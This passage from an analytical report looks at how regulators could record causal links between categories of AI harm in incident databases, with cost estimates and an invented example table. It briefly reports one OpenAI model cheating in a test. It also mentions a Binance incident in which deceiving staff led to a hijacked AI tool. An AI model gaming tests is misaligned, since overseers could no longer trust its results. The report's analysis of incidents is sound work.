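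Investigators must be able to enter "unknown" as a value, and software shouldn't treat it as zero. If they had to enter a number for the Binance link, they would be making it up. To estimate it, they would need to know how often attackers deceive staff without getting any further. Binance reported stopping 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, but dividing one success by 58 attempts would be a mistake, because the news reports don't show how many of the 57 involved deceiving anyone or which stage they reached.

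The conditions and the date show when a link may no longer apply. Vaid's result came from one OpenAI model, and a newer Claude model never cheated in the same kind of test. The conditions for the Binance link may not exist at a company that gives its AI tools fewer permissions.

Each link should also use the identifiers of a particular version of the list. If an editor later splits "cyberattacks" into two categories, someone has to decide which one each old link refers to. AIRO could supply some of the shared terms, since Golpayegani and colleagues have integrated it into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard maintained by a community group. They also point out that the MIT taxonomy is available only as a spreadsheet, so someone would first have to convert it to a similar machine-readable format.

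A link from one incident is different from a link between categories. The Binance record shows at most that deceiving staff once led to a hijacked AI tool. A category link, like CanPrecede in software, is a claim that one kind of event can lead to another in general. Analysts should therefore keep incident sequences and category links in separate tables, and cite the cases or experiments behind each category link.

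### Cost and what the links can calculate

If 20 experts each spent five minutes on every ordered pair of the 24 MIT subdomains, a full graph would take them 920 hours in total. If a regulator instead received 200 serious incident reports a year, and investigators spent 15 minutes recording each of two causal links per report, this would add 100 hours a year to investigations that have to happen anyway.

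A link table saves more work later, when a new subdomain is added. Experts would have to compare the new subdomain with all the others in a full graph, but it needs no entry in the link table until someone finds evidence of a connection. Disputes about a link also don't change the category counts.

Even without strengths, the sequences allow some useful calculations. In an invented example, a regulator has records of 100 incidents:

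| Main category | Incidents | Incidents that began with deception of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 22 |
| Fraud | 35 | 15 |
| Leaked records | 25 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

The sequences show that deception of staff started 45 incidents, more than any main category contains. If the regulator counted only the main categories, cyberattacks would come first and deception of staff would not appear.

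Better protection against deception might prevent fewer than 45 incidents, because some attackers would find another way in. If between a third and all of those incidents depended on the deception, eliminating it would prevent between 15 and 45. A rival project that halved cyberattacks would prevent 20, so nobody could tell which project would prevent more until someone narrowed the range. The incident reports would also have the usual reporting biases.

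A full causal graph with link strengths can estimate how often two harms will occur together, trace one intervention's effects on every later harm, and calculate the effect of feedback loops. A table of recorded links can't do this reliably, because most link strengths are unknown and most pairs of harms without a recorded link haven't been examined. Like the MIT incident tracker, the table would also miss most harms that build up gradually.

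The two designs can be used together when a decision justifies the effort. For example, a regulator comparing staff training with tighter controls on internal AI tools could take the relevant links from the table, ask experts to estimate their strengths, and calculate the result for that small graph. The experts would also have to look for relevant links that haven't yet appeared in any incident, such as whether tighter controls would push employees towards AI tools that the company doesn't monitor.
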